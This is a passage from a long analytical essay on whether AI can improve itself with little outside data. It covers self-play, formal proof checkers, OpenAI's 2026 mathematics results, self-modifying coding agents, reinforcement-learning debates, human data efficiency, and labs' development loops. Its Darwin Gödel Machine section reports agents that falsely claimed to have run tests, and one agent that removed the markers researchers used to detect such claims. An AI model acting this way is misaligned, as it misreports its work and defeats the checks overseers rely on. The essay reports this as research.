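But self-play doesn't guarantee that a program has practised everything that matters. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a leading Go program that had learned mainly through self-play. The new program won more than 97 per cent of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. It let KataGo build a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, a danger that KataGo didn't detect until too late. A strong human amateur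 learned to do the same. The rules had scored all of KataGo's training games correctly, but those games hadn't adequately covered this kind of position. The weakness shows that self-play can leave large gaps that all copies of a program share. It is not strictly an argument for outside data, since another program found it without any new information about Go.

AlphaZero also needed a separate network for each game. Schaul contrasts such systems, which can reach mastery from scratch, with language models, which start with broad competence but may be less efficient at learning beyond it. Most later work tries to combine the two approaches.

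### Practising proofs

A proof checker such as Lean accepts or rejects a proof mechanically, just as the rules of Go determine who wins a game. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) describes a language model trained on its own proofs. People collected statements of varying difficulty without their proofs, and the model could prove only a few at first. Each proof that Lean accepted became training data. After eight rounds, the model solved 41.2 per cent of a set of olympiad-style problems, compared with 29.3 per cent for the best earlier system.

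The collection was necessary because mathematics has no opponent that is always exactly as strong as the learner. A beginner Go program that plays a copy of itself always gets a suitable game, but a randomly chosen mathematical statement is likely to be trivial, false or far too hard.

Google DeepMind obtained a much larger supply of problems for AlphaProof (Hubert et al., *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The company first trained a network on code and mathematical text, and then on proofs from Mathlib, the library of mathematics that people have written in Lean. Another model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these, searching through possible proof steps much as AlphaZero searches through moves, and learned from the attempts that Lean accepted.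 Some translations garbled the original problem but were still usable for practice, because Lean accepts only a correct proof of the translated statement.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained while working on the answer. It generated many variations on the problem, such as special cases and weaker claims, and practised on these before returning to the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Some problems took it up to three days, and people had translated the questions into Lean by hand.

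AlphaProof is good evidence that practice with a checker can take a system far beyond its examples. But its problems and early training came from human mathematics, whereas AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go.

### The new mathematics of 2026

AI companies have since moved on to unsolved problems. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on long-standing open problems, each with a formal proof in Lean. The company said its system produced the mathematical arguments, while people helped prepare the manuscripts and formal proofs. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google have also reported advances.

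In September OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which claims that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026), OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 per cent of these problems and special cases of another 27 per cent. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI reported progress on roughly one in eleven.

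The manuscripts differ greatly in how far anyone has checked them. About 42 per cent of the main results have a complete formal proof in Lean. For the rest, readers must rely on OpenAI's own review or check the arguments themselves. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error. The error was in one argument, but the other two manuscripts used a construction that depended on that argument, as Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* explains. OpenAI also revised fourteen more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos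 de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

A formal proof removes most of this doubt. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from a set of definitions, but not that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. For example, it would accept a proof that every whole number that is both even and odd is divisible by 7, because there are no such numbers. Someone therefore has to read the statement, though not necessarily the proof.

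One of the October results is about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis holds that all the zeros in the vertical strip between 0 and 1 lie on its central line, at 1/2. The new result excludes zeros to the right of 7/8 and, by symmetry, to the left of 1/8. Leech and colleagues consider this unprecedented if it is true. They point out that the formal statement is only nine lines long and uses Mathlib's standard definition of the function, so there is little room for it to mean something else. Another group has repeated the computer check. But when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed in general that the formal statements matched the original problems. The release also includes an answer to a famous question about equations in fractions, and its proof depends on two new results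 that nobody had yet confirmed.

The clearest example of what a checker can do came later that month, when OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. The written version is 1,147 pages long and the formal one about a million lines. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five outside physicists checked that the formal proof addressed the right problem and said in November that they were satisfied. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. They could accept the result because Lean checked the argument and they had to judge only the statement. The result covers half of the official problem and leaves the other half, the "mass gap", open.

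The Navier–Stokes proof also has a formal version, but a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that it doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the formal version probably solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for a solution, has so far said only that the problem has "apparently" been solved, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

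### What the models had learned first

All these systems started with a great deal of human mathematics. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, thinks ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. He knows of no comparable groundwork for the mass gap, and guesses that a solution is a long way off. The stated contribution of the zeta function manuscript is to make two existing methods compatible. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, running code and consulting stored material from the internet.

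Users may have contributed too. Two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas. N+'s *¿En Qué Consiste el Problema del Milenio 'Navier Stokes'?* reports that the company denied this but did not rule out that anonymised user data had helped improve its models.

None of this disqualifies the results as evidence for the self-contained model, which allows any amount of starting data. Open problems in mathematics are derivable questions in the sense used earlier, and computers now seem able to derive answers to some very hard ones from what people had already written. The open-system view is harder to defend if it rules this out.

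The results are weaker evidence about self-practice. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* doesn't describe how the company trained the model. OpenAI says that nearly every October manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat this claim as unverified until others can use the model. It is also unclear whether people chose all the problems. Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of them, because they are very specific or contradict what experts believed, and OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. If the model did pose some of the problems, it was working more like Schaul's sealed mathematician than like a student with a list of exercises.

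### Absolute Zero

Programming offers a similar check, because running a program shows what it does. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao et al., 2025) used this check to train a language model on tasks that the model set for itself. It obtained the answers by running code, whereas R-Zero used the model's majority vote as its answer key.

Each task involves a short program, an input and the resulting output. In the first kind of task, the model predicts the output from the program and the input. In the second, it is given the program and the output and finds an input that would produce that output. In the third, it writes the program from examples of inputs and outputs. For example, if a program sorts a list and reverses it, the model might have to predict that [3, 1, 2] becomes [3, 2, 1], or write such a program from a few examples.

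The same model writes the tasks and solves them. The researchers run each proposed program more than once to make sure that it works and always gives the same result. If s is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the reward for proposing the task is

1 − s, if s is above 0 and below 1, and otherwise 0

The process started with a single program that returns its input. The solver earns a reward of 1 when running the code confirms its answer. A task earns 0.875 if the solver gets it right once in eight attempts, and nothing if the solver always or never gets it right.

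Training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model with 7 billion parameters, from 56.6 to 61.6 on programming tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests. The larger gain was in mathematics, which the self-set tasks didn't directly cover. The model's combined average was slightly higher than that of similar models trained on thousands of problems written by people.

Despite its name, the method starts with a model that has already been trained on a large part of the internet, including a lot of code. The size of the improvement depends heavily on that model. The combined average rose by 5.7 points for the version with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for 7 billion and 13.2 for 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from a different family, gained only about 3 points. The larger gains in better-prepared models suggest that the method builds on existing ability rather than creating it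 from nothing.

Running the code also checks only the answers, not whether a task is worth learning. A task can be difficult merely because it is tedious, like multiplying long numbers by hand. The researchers found that training the model to propose better tasks helped only a little compared with training it to solve them.

### Programs that rewrite programs

Absolute Zero changes a model's weights but not its training procedure. Zenil and colleagues point out that an intelligence explosion also requires the procedure that produces better systems to improve.

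Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses language models to propose changes to a program, runs the changed versions, and keeps those that score best as the starting point for more changes. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, from 1969. It also improved the software that assigns jobs to Google's computers, recovering about 0.7 per cent of the company's computing power.

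Chen and colleagues cite AlphaEvolve as a system whose discoveries feed back into the development of AI. AlphaEvolve did shorten the training of Gemini, the family of models it runs on, but only by about 1 per cent. If every new generation of Gemini took 1 per cent less time to train than the last, halving the training time would take 69 generations. AlphaEvolve's developers described the gains as moderate and said that each round of feedback takes months.

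The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) attempts self-modification more directly. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but it tests its changes instead of proving that they help. Jenny Zhang and colleagues began with a coding agent made up of a fixed language model and a program that gives the model tools. In each round, they selected an agent from a growing archive, had a model diagnose one of the agent's failures, and let the agent rewrite its own program to fix it. The new version then attempted a set of coding tasks and joined the archive if it still worked.

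After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on tasks from the software test SWE-bench had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. It had given itself better tools for editing files, for example, and had started trying several solutions and choosing among them.

The researchers tested whether the agents had also become better at *improving* by repeating the process with the original agent making all the changes. The best score was then only 39 per cent. Improved agents therefore seem to have made better changes than the original would have, which is what recursive self-improvement requires. The result is limited because each run took about two weeks and was expensive, so the comparison rests on very few runs. The language model and the rules for choosing agents also stayed the same, so the agent could learn to use the model better but couldn't make the model more intelligent. Chen and colleagues mention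 a related problem in automated research, "scientific amnesia", in which behaviour improves from one project to the next but no knowledge about method accumulates.

The experiment also produced a small example of cheating. Some agents claimed to have run tests that they had never run. When the researchers set the system to reduce these false claims, one agent removed the markers that the researchers used to detect them. The computer still scored the agent as instructed, but without the markers, its perfect score no longer measured honesty.

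### New ability or old ability?

Absolute Zero depends on its starting model, which raises the question of whether self-practice gives language models new abilities or only draws out abilities they learned from human text. If it only draws out existing abilities, it would stop improving a model once it had drawn out all of them.

Yue and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If a model makes n attempts and c of them are right, the estimate is

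pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With one attempt, pass@k measures how reliable a model is. With hundreds, it measures how many problems the model can solve at all.

A model's score with one attempt per problem can differ greatly from its score with many. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the others scores 50 per cent with any number of attempts. One that solves each problem 5 per cent of the time scores 5 per cent with one attempt but more than 99 per cent with a hundred.

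Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern when they compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Given 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems in a 2024 competition, the original model solved every problem the trained one did, plus four more. Training seemed to make the model concentrate on the approaches that had worked most often and abandon others that it occasionally needed.

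One objection is that the original model could have been guessing. The answers in this competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions and found valid reasoning in most of the hard cases they examined. They also found the same pattern in programming, where guessing is much less likely to work. But when Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as right only if a judging model also approved of its reasoning, the trained model kept its lead with any number of attempts. Their result depends on how well the judge recognises bad reasoning.

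Shao and colleagues provided the most surprising evidence for the sceptical side in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). They rewarded the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, and its score on a standard mathematics test still rose by about 21 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by about 29. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of this improvement must have come from something the model could already do. The effect largely disappeared in other model families. This is a reason for caution about Absolute Zero and R-Zero, whose best results are for Qwen models.

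Nvidia researchers reply in *ProRL* (2025) that most experiments stop too early. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems from mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. On some puzzles, the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had, while the trained model solved nearly all of them. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests, which resemble material the original model had already seen often, the trained model did little better than the original, or even worse, when both had many attempts, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

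Later in 2025, Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue ran a more controlled test. They trained small models from scratch on artificial reasoning problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Reinforcement learning produced new ability, by the pass@k standard, on problems a little harder than those in the initial training, but not on problems the model had already mastered or that were far out of its reach. Skills carried over to an unfamiliar setting only if that setting had made up at least around 1 per cent of the initial training data.

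This fits most of the conflicting results. A model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from, like Schaul's mathematician who is rewarded only for proving the Riemann hypothesis. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, it has less than a 1 per cent chance of solving it in 6,400 attempts. AlphaGo Zero never had this difficulty, because every game has a winner even when both players are terrible. A model that practises proofs or programs needs either a starting ability that sometimes succeeds or a series of easier problems that lead up to the hard ones. AlphaProof's variations and Absolute Zero's self-set tasks both provide such a series.

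The mathematical results of 2026 don't settle the dispute, because nobody can compare the models with versions of themselves that had no reinforcement learning. But they make the sceptical result less comforting if it is read to mean that a model trained only on text already "had" the Yang–Mills proof, since it would have written it with some minute probability. If training raises that probability from one in a trillion to one in ten, it makes the difference between not having a proof and having one.

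A high pass@k is more useful when a checker can identify the correct attempts. A model that solves every problem 5 per cent of the time is extremely useful if Lean can pick out a correct attempt from a hundred, but without a way to tell which attempts are right, its users would get a wrong answer 95 per cent of the time.

### Where exact verdicts run out

The rules of Go, the Lean proof checker and a program executor all provide checks that are cheap to run, exact and repeatable. A learner can run millions of them, trust each result, and get the same answer to the same question even after the learner itself has changed. Most work lacks at least one of these properties. A drug trial can give a fairly reliable answer, but it is expensive and takes years. A reader can quickly judge whether an essay is persuasive, but another reader may disagree. An election produces an exact result, but nobody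 can rerun it to see whether a different speech would have helped.

Mathematics itself has such tasks. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) concerns ten research-level problems whose solutions are written in ordinary mathematical language, which makes them hard to judge without an expert. Translating a proof into Lean lets a computer check it, but the Navier–Stokes case shows that the translation can be a different proof. As Zenil and colleagues point out, generating candidates has become so easy that deciding which to keep is now the bottleneck.

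Lean also doesn't measure which theorems are worth proving. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the October manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Lean had verified just one. Chen and colleagues regard choosing what deserves evaluation as a separate problem that better verifiers don't solve. A company could train a model to predict what Buzzard and his colleagues would find interesting, but a system trained against that learned judge could learn to exploit it.

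## How much a capable learner must still observe of the world

When no rulebook, proof checker or program can determine whether an answer is right, a learner has to observe something in the world, such as a patient, a customer or a crystal. How fast AI could improve then depends largely on how many observations it needs. If a system could learn a new job from a few weeks of records, the transformation could be almost as fast under the open-system view as under the self-contained one.

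### A child's words and a model's tokens

The usual comparison is with a child. According to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), which reports on a contest to train language models on small amounts of text, children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age 13, while today's models train on trillions. The paper gives the gap as five to six orders of magnitude, but four to five would fit those figures better, since a trillion is ten thousand times 100 million. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel extends the count to adulthood. At about 2,000 words an hour, a person takes in about 200 million tokens by then, and he estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. The ratio is therefore roughly 50,000 to a million.

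These totals aren't directly comparable, because a leading model also learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages. Grammar allows a narrower comparison. The BLiMP test contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one construction, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 0.5. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) followed two small models through about 300 billion tokens of training, more than 2,000 times a child's 100 million words. At the end, the smaller model scored 0.744 and the larger 0.805.

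Entrants in the BabyLM contest have done as well with far less text. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best of them, GPT-BERT, scored 0.81 after training on 10 million words and 0.86 after 100 million. People score about 0.9. On this test, a model trained on 10 million words matched one trained on more than 20,000 times as many. The comparison is rough, because the larger model may have come close to its final score long before its training ended. Also, a third of GPT-BERT's text came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a much larger language model, so GPT-BERT may have indirectly gained some of what that model learned from its own training data. The result still suggests that the huge word counts partly reflect training methods that nobody had tried to make data-efficient.

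Children remain well ahead on harder constructions. A model trained on 10 million words scored 0.65 on a test of the rarer patterns that linguists argue about, and models barely beat chance at forming questions, even when trained on more text. Children reach roughly adult grammar by age five, after hearing about 50 million words. They also hear each sentence once, while most of the models train on their text three to ten times. Bazin and colleagues found no consistent benefit from replacing Wikipedia articles with speech addressed to children, and conclude that children and models learn in different ways.

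### Using computing power in place of data

If text is scarce and computing power is not, a developer can try to get more out of the same text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested how far this can go with 200 million tokens. Repeating the text helped at first, but then the models began to memorise it and did worse on new text. Larger models ran into the same trouble. The researchers largely cured it with weight decay, a penalty that pulls a model's weights towards zero, at up to 30 times the usual strength. The loss of a model with N billion parameters then followed

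loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

so on this text even an infinitely large model would not get below 3.43. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowered this floor to 3.27. When the researchers combined both methods, they estimated that the standard approach would need 5.17 times as much data to match the result, even with unlimited computing power.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, went further with 100 million tokens, which their models read up to 960 times in total. Each model in a chain learned from the real text as well as its predecessor's probabilities, so it could improve on its predecessor, which a perfect copy can't do, as shown earlier. The combined models did as well as a baseline would with about 12.9 times as much data. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, show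 that using more computing power under an earlier recipe eventually made the predicted results worse. They corrected this by adjusting the training settings to the scale of each run and by averaging several models. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) reports that models which run the same layers more than once also need fewer tokens to reach a given loss.

All of these experiments were small. Kim and colleagues predict by extrapolation that the savings would persist with more text, but nobody has demonstrated them on trillions of tokens. A factor of 5 or 13 is also far smaller than 50,000.

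Larger models alone probably can't close the gap either. Dwarkesh bases this argument on a well-known formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained once on U tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/U^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. When developers divide a fixed amount of computing power optimally between model size and data, the published constants make the size term about 0.8 times the data term. An infinitely large model removes the size term, so the data term can grow to 1.8 times its old value without increasing the total loss. With β at about 0.28, that reduces the data needed by a factor of roughly eight. Dwarkesh rounds this to ten and concludes that humans are on a different curve. The conclusion is reasonable for current methods, but the formula doesn't cover learning methods that haven't been invented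 yet.

It is hard to say whether leading models need less data than they used to for the same ability. Dwarkesh doubts that they do and, like Epoch AI, suspects that most of the improvement came from better data. Forethought is much more optimistic about future progress but also finds the historical trend unclear. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), whose writer admits to having no experience of training language models, examines the cost of matching GPT-2, which has fallen about 600-fold since 2019. It tentatively attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to engineering and 8 to better data. The estimate concerns money, not the amount of data, but if it is roughly right, better data contributed more than better algorithms.

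Learning from results can be even less efficient than learning from text. If a model only finds out whether its final answer was right, it gains at most one bit per attempt. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that reasoning models often write more than 10,000 tokens before they get that bit. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts gains about 0.08 bits from each on average. In mathematics, this inefficiency uses only extra computing power, because the model can try again immediately. It would matter far more if each attempt required constructing a building or giving a patient a course of treatment.

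### What people start with

People are the best evidence that a learner can need much less data. Transformer and Dwarkesh both note that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. A common reply is that the teenager doesn't start from nothing. A contributor to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a discussion on LessWrong, describes those hours as the last stage of a "roughly two decade-long pretraining run". Even counting the earlier years, Dwarkesh finds that Waymo and Tesla needed at least a thousand times as much data. The LessWrong contributor gives a 60 per cent chance that an enlarged version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, though this version would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's present hardware.

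Humans may inherit some of their learning from evolution. The linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, in *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, argue that training a language model is more like evolution than like a childhood. If so, the model's trillions of tokens should be compared with the experience of all our ancestors. Dwarkesh objects that the genome is too small to hold anything like a trained network. Its three billion letters would fit in less than a gigabyte, while a leading model's weights take up terabytes. He thinks evolution found good settings and goals for learning, and that each person still does the learning.

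This rules out inheriting encyclopedic knowledge, but a few megabytes of well-chosen assumptions could save a learner an enormous amount of experience. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) reports the neuroscientist Anthony Zador's argument that animals are born with strong biases about what to learn, which the genome stores in compressed form. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes artificial versions, in which a small "genomic" network generates the weights of a larger one, so that the larger network works well from the start.

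Our senses are another possible source. A person takes in far more through sight and touch than through words, and Dwarkesh puts the total at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. But he notes that blind and deaf people are just as intelligent without much of this input. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the essayist Gwern adds that giving models images and sound has not made them dramatically more efficient. Culture explains even less of the gap, because models have read the same textbooks as students and still need many more exercises.

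Human learning therefore shows that a physical system can learn a great deal from little data, but not how hard it is to find the right starting assumptions. Evolution found them over hundreds of millions of years of contact with the world. Forethought argues that AI companies can search for them far more deliberately. It also notes that models can already learn without retraining, as when a model reads an unfamiliar manual in its prompt and uses it straight away. Forethought isn't sure that training from scratch will ever match human efficiency, so its forecast relies partly on extending this ability from a single document to months of work.

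### Practice at mathematics and performance elsewhere

A system could also need less data about each job if practice in one field helped in others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 reasoning models on mathematics, science, coding, planning and following instructions. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics had not improved much elsewhere. The researchers then trained copies of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. Copies trained by reinforcement learning generally improved in other fields too, while copies trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities.

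How much a learner must observe also depends on what it already knows. In another 2025 study, Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to about 92,000 problems in six fields. Training on other fields raised scores in mathematics, coding and science, which are all common in the text used for initial training. Scores in logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning about tables improved substantially only when the model trained on them directly. This suggests that training on other fields mostly sharpens knowledge a model already has, and so helps less in fields where little text exists. Consistent with this, models in the SPICE experiments described earlier improved most in the subjects their documents covered.

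Neither study tested drafting a contract or treating a patient, so they don't show how far mathematics helps with such work. The signs for physical tasks are poor so far. Dwarkesh notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while robots have not learned to do complex, open-ended work from millions of hours of recorded demonstrations. Like Reed, he points to the very specific training material that AI companies buy. Their suppliers advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files or write realistic securities filings.

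### Passing a test and doing the job

A gain in a field may be smaller in practice than it appears. Reed's example of a misleading proxy was the automatic grader of the software test SWE-bench. In 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of the projects involved to review 296 patches written by AI. After adjusting for the maintainers' rejection of some human patches that the projects had accepted, METR found that they would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the automatic tests. The score therefore measured something easier than the job, though the models might have been able to fix the problems if they had been given a chance to respond to criticism, as a human programmer would.

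People who use AI can also misjudge how useful it is. In an earlier METR experiment, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and were allowed to use AI on a random selection of the tasks. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use it, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown is little evidence about today's models. The misjudgement is more relevant here, because a company that judged whether a new model was better by its users' impressions could be misled in the same way.

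### What nobody has written down

Much of what workers know is never written down. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue describes tacit knowledge, undocumented procedures, and records that never leave a company as the internet's dark matter. He argues that models would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at programming if developers had equally complete data on those tasks. He wants a data effort on the scale of Stargate, OpenAI's giant computing project.

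His plan would begin by listing the missing data, working backwards from what a model in 2030 would probably still do badly. AI companies would then license private records, or buy whole businesses to get them. They would persuade other firms to stop deleting old files, and might even run companies at a loss for their data. He argues that obscure data become more valuable as models improve. If a job has 20 steps and a model gets each right 99 per cent of the time, it completes the job without a mistake only 82 per cent of the time. Records of the rare cases it gets wrong could turn a model that assists workers into one that can replace them.

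willdepue accepts that someone might invent a much more efficient learner, but answers, like Reed, that efficiency can't replace data that don't exist. This applies less widely than he suggests. An expert's skill does exist, and an efficient learner might pick it up by watching a few people work and asking questions. That is how apprentices learn, and Forethought expects AI to do something similar in highly specific roles. One reader of willdepue's essay proposes models that learn on the job inside a customer's own systems and send nothing back to the developer. Such models would need less central collection, and firms would have less reason to refuse.

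Records can also be useless without someone who understands them. Two columns of factory readings may be identical because one is a copy of the other, or because two sensors happened to agree that day. A reader can't tell which from the numbers alone, but an engineer who knows the machine could answer in a minute. Transformer reports that sceptics see a related catch-22 in synthetic data, because models don't yet understand messy workplaces well enough to simulate them.

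Experiments that nobody has run are a harder problem. Suppose an existing treatment helps 50 per cent of patients and a new one helps 55 per cent. A conventional trial needs about 1,560 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It needs that many mostly because individual patients' responses vary by chance, and a more intelligent analyst can't remove that variation by reasoning. Knowing more about each patient would reduce it somewhat, and a better researcher would run fewer trials of treatments that don't work. So superior intelligence might greatly reduce the number of experiments needed but not shorten each one much.

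### Protein structures and an enzyme system

AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, illustrates how much a learner can do with old measurements. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scientists have been filling since 1971. Measuring a single structure could take months or years. In a 2020 contest, AlphaFold predicted structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as the measurements.

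AlphaFold generated some of its own training data. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), John Jumper and colleagues used an early version to predict the structures of about 350,000 further sequences, then trained a new version on the confident predictions together with the real structures, which improved its accuracy. AlphaFold also compares each protein with related ones from other species, and its accuracy drops considerably when it can find fewer than about 30 of them. Its success therefore depended on gene sequencing as well as on the archive of structures.

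Later work suggests that fewer structures might have been enough. OpenFold, a public reconstruction of AlphaFold, reached nearly the same accuracy when trained on about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the usual number. A good design can apparently replace most of the examples. But people found that design after decades of work on the same archive, and they needed new measurements to know that it was good. Few other fields have an archive like it. One reader of willdepue's essay points out that measurements of cells are so sparse that nobody understands the processes well enough to simulate them.

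A more recent case concerns data that were not public. In September 2026, Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the discovery is poor evidence that a model can do without new measurements, because researchers had supplied some. Claude may still have contributed, since a fresh reader can notice things in old results that their owners missed. Judging its contribution would require comparing what the group already knew with what Claude concluded.

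### Laboratories that run themselves

An AI could also make the measurements itself. In 2023 the builders of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other software identified the products from X-ray patterns. Josh Leeman and colleagues examined the published results in 2024 and concluded that the laboratory had not discovered any new materials. They thought most of the supposed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were mixed at random instead of in the fixed places expected. The X-ray readings were real, but the software missed this when interpreting them, so the system counted failures as successes and the measurements did not correct its mistakes.

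Whereas A-Lab tried many materials once or a few times each, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had a model work repeatedly on one problem. In February 2026 they reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 chemical mixtures, in only six rounds, for producing a protein outside living cells. Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested the mixtures, and the model used each round's results to plan the next. The best mixtures reduced the cost of production by 40 per cent compared with the previous best method. The result covers one protein, and people still handled the reagents and improved the procedures.

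## What still enters AI laboratories' development loop from outside

AI companies use a much larger loop than Ginkgo's to develop their own models, and those models now do a large share of the work in it. Whether the loop is becoming self-contained depends on what still comes in from outside at each stage.

### How companies build a frontier model

Companies publish few details about how they build frontier models (the most capable models at a given time), so the table describes the usual stages rather than any one company's process.

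| Stage | What the company does | What comes in from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Trains a network to predict text, code and images | New web pages, scanned books, licensed archives |
| Training on selected material | Continues with less but better data, some of it written by models | Experts' worked examples, and real documents that models rewrite or expand |
| Reinforcement learning | Has the model attempt tasks and rewards success | Tasks and graders that people design and sell |
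| Training in conduct | Rewards the answers that people, or models applying written rules, prefer | People's comparisons, and the rules |
| Testing | Measures abilities and looks for dangerous behaviour | New test questions, hired attackers, outside evaluators |
| Release | Sells access to the model | Conversations, ratings, bug reports and money |

Laboratories need chips and electricity from outside at every stage of development. They also need human input, though models have already replaced some of it. In 2022, Anthropic described constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares answers by applying a short written list of principles. This reduced the human input on harmful answers from many thousands of judgements to that list.

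Data written by models often start from human writing. Synthetic data made up 40 per cent of the training mixture for Microsoft's Phi-4, according to its technical report (2024). To produce them, the researchers gave models passages from web pages, books and code to rewrite or turn into exercises. Judging by the synthetic share alone would therefore understate how much Phi-4 depended on human writing.

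Input from users can enter the development loop quickly. In 2025, the maker of the code editor Cursor described how it trained its autocomplete model on whether programmers accepted each suggestion. It could release a new version and collect the data for the next training step in about two hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. Autocomplete is a narrow task with millions of users, so this is close to the best case for learning from the outside world.

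### What companies buy

Most published figures for spending on data are press estimates, but a few come from better sources. Before its 2024 share sale, Reddit told investors it had signed data licensing contracts worth $203 million over two to three years. In a case brought by authors, a court found in 2025 that Anthropic had spent many millions of dollars on printed books, which its contractors cut apart and scanned. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle claims over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That payment was compensation, so it isn't a market price for data.

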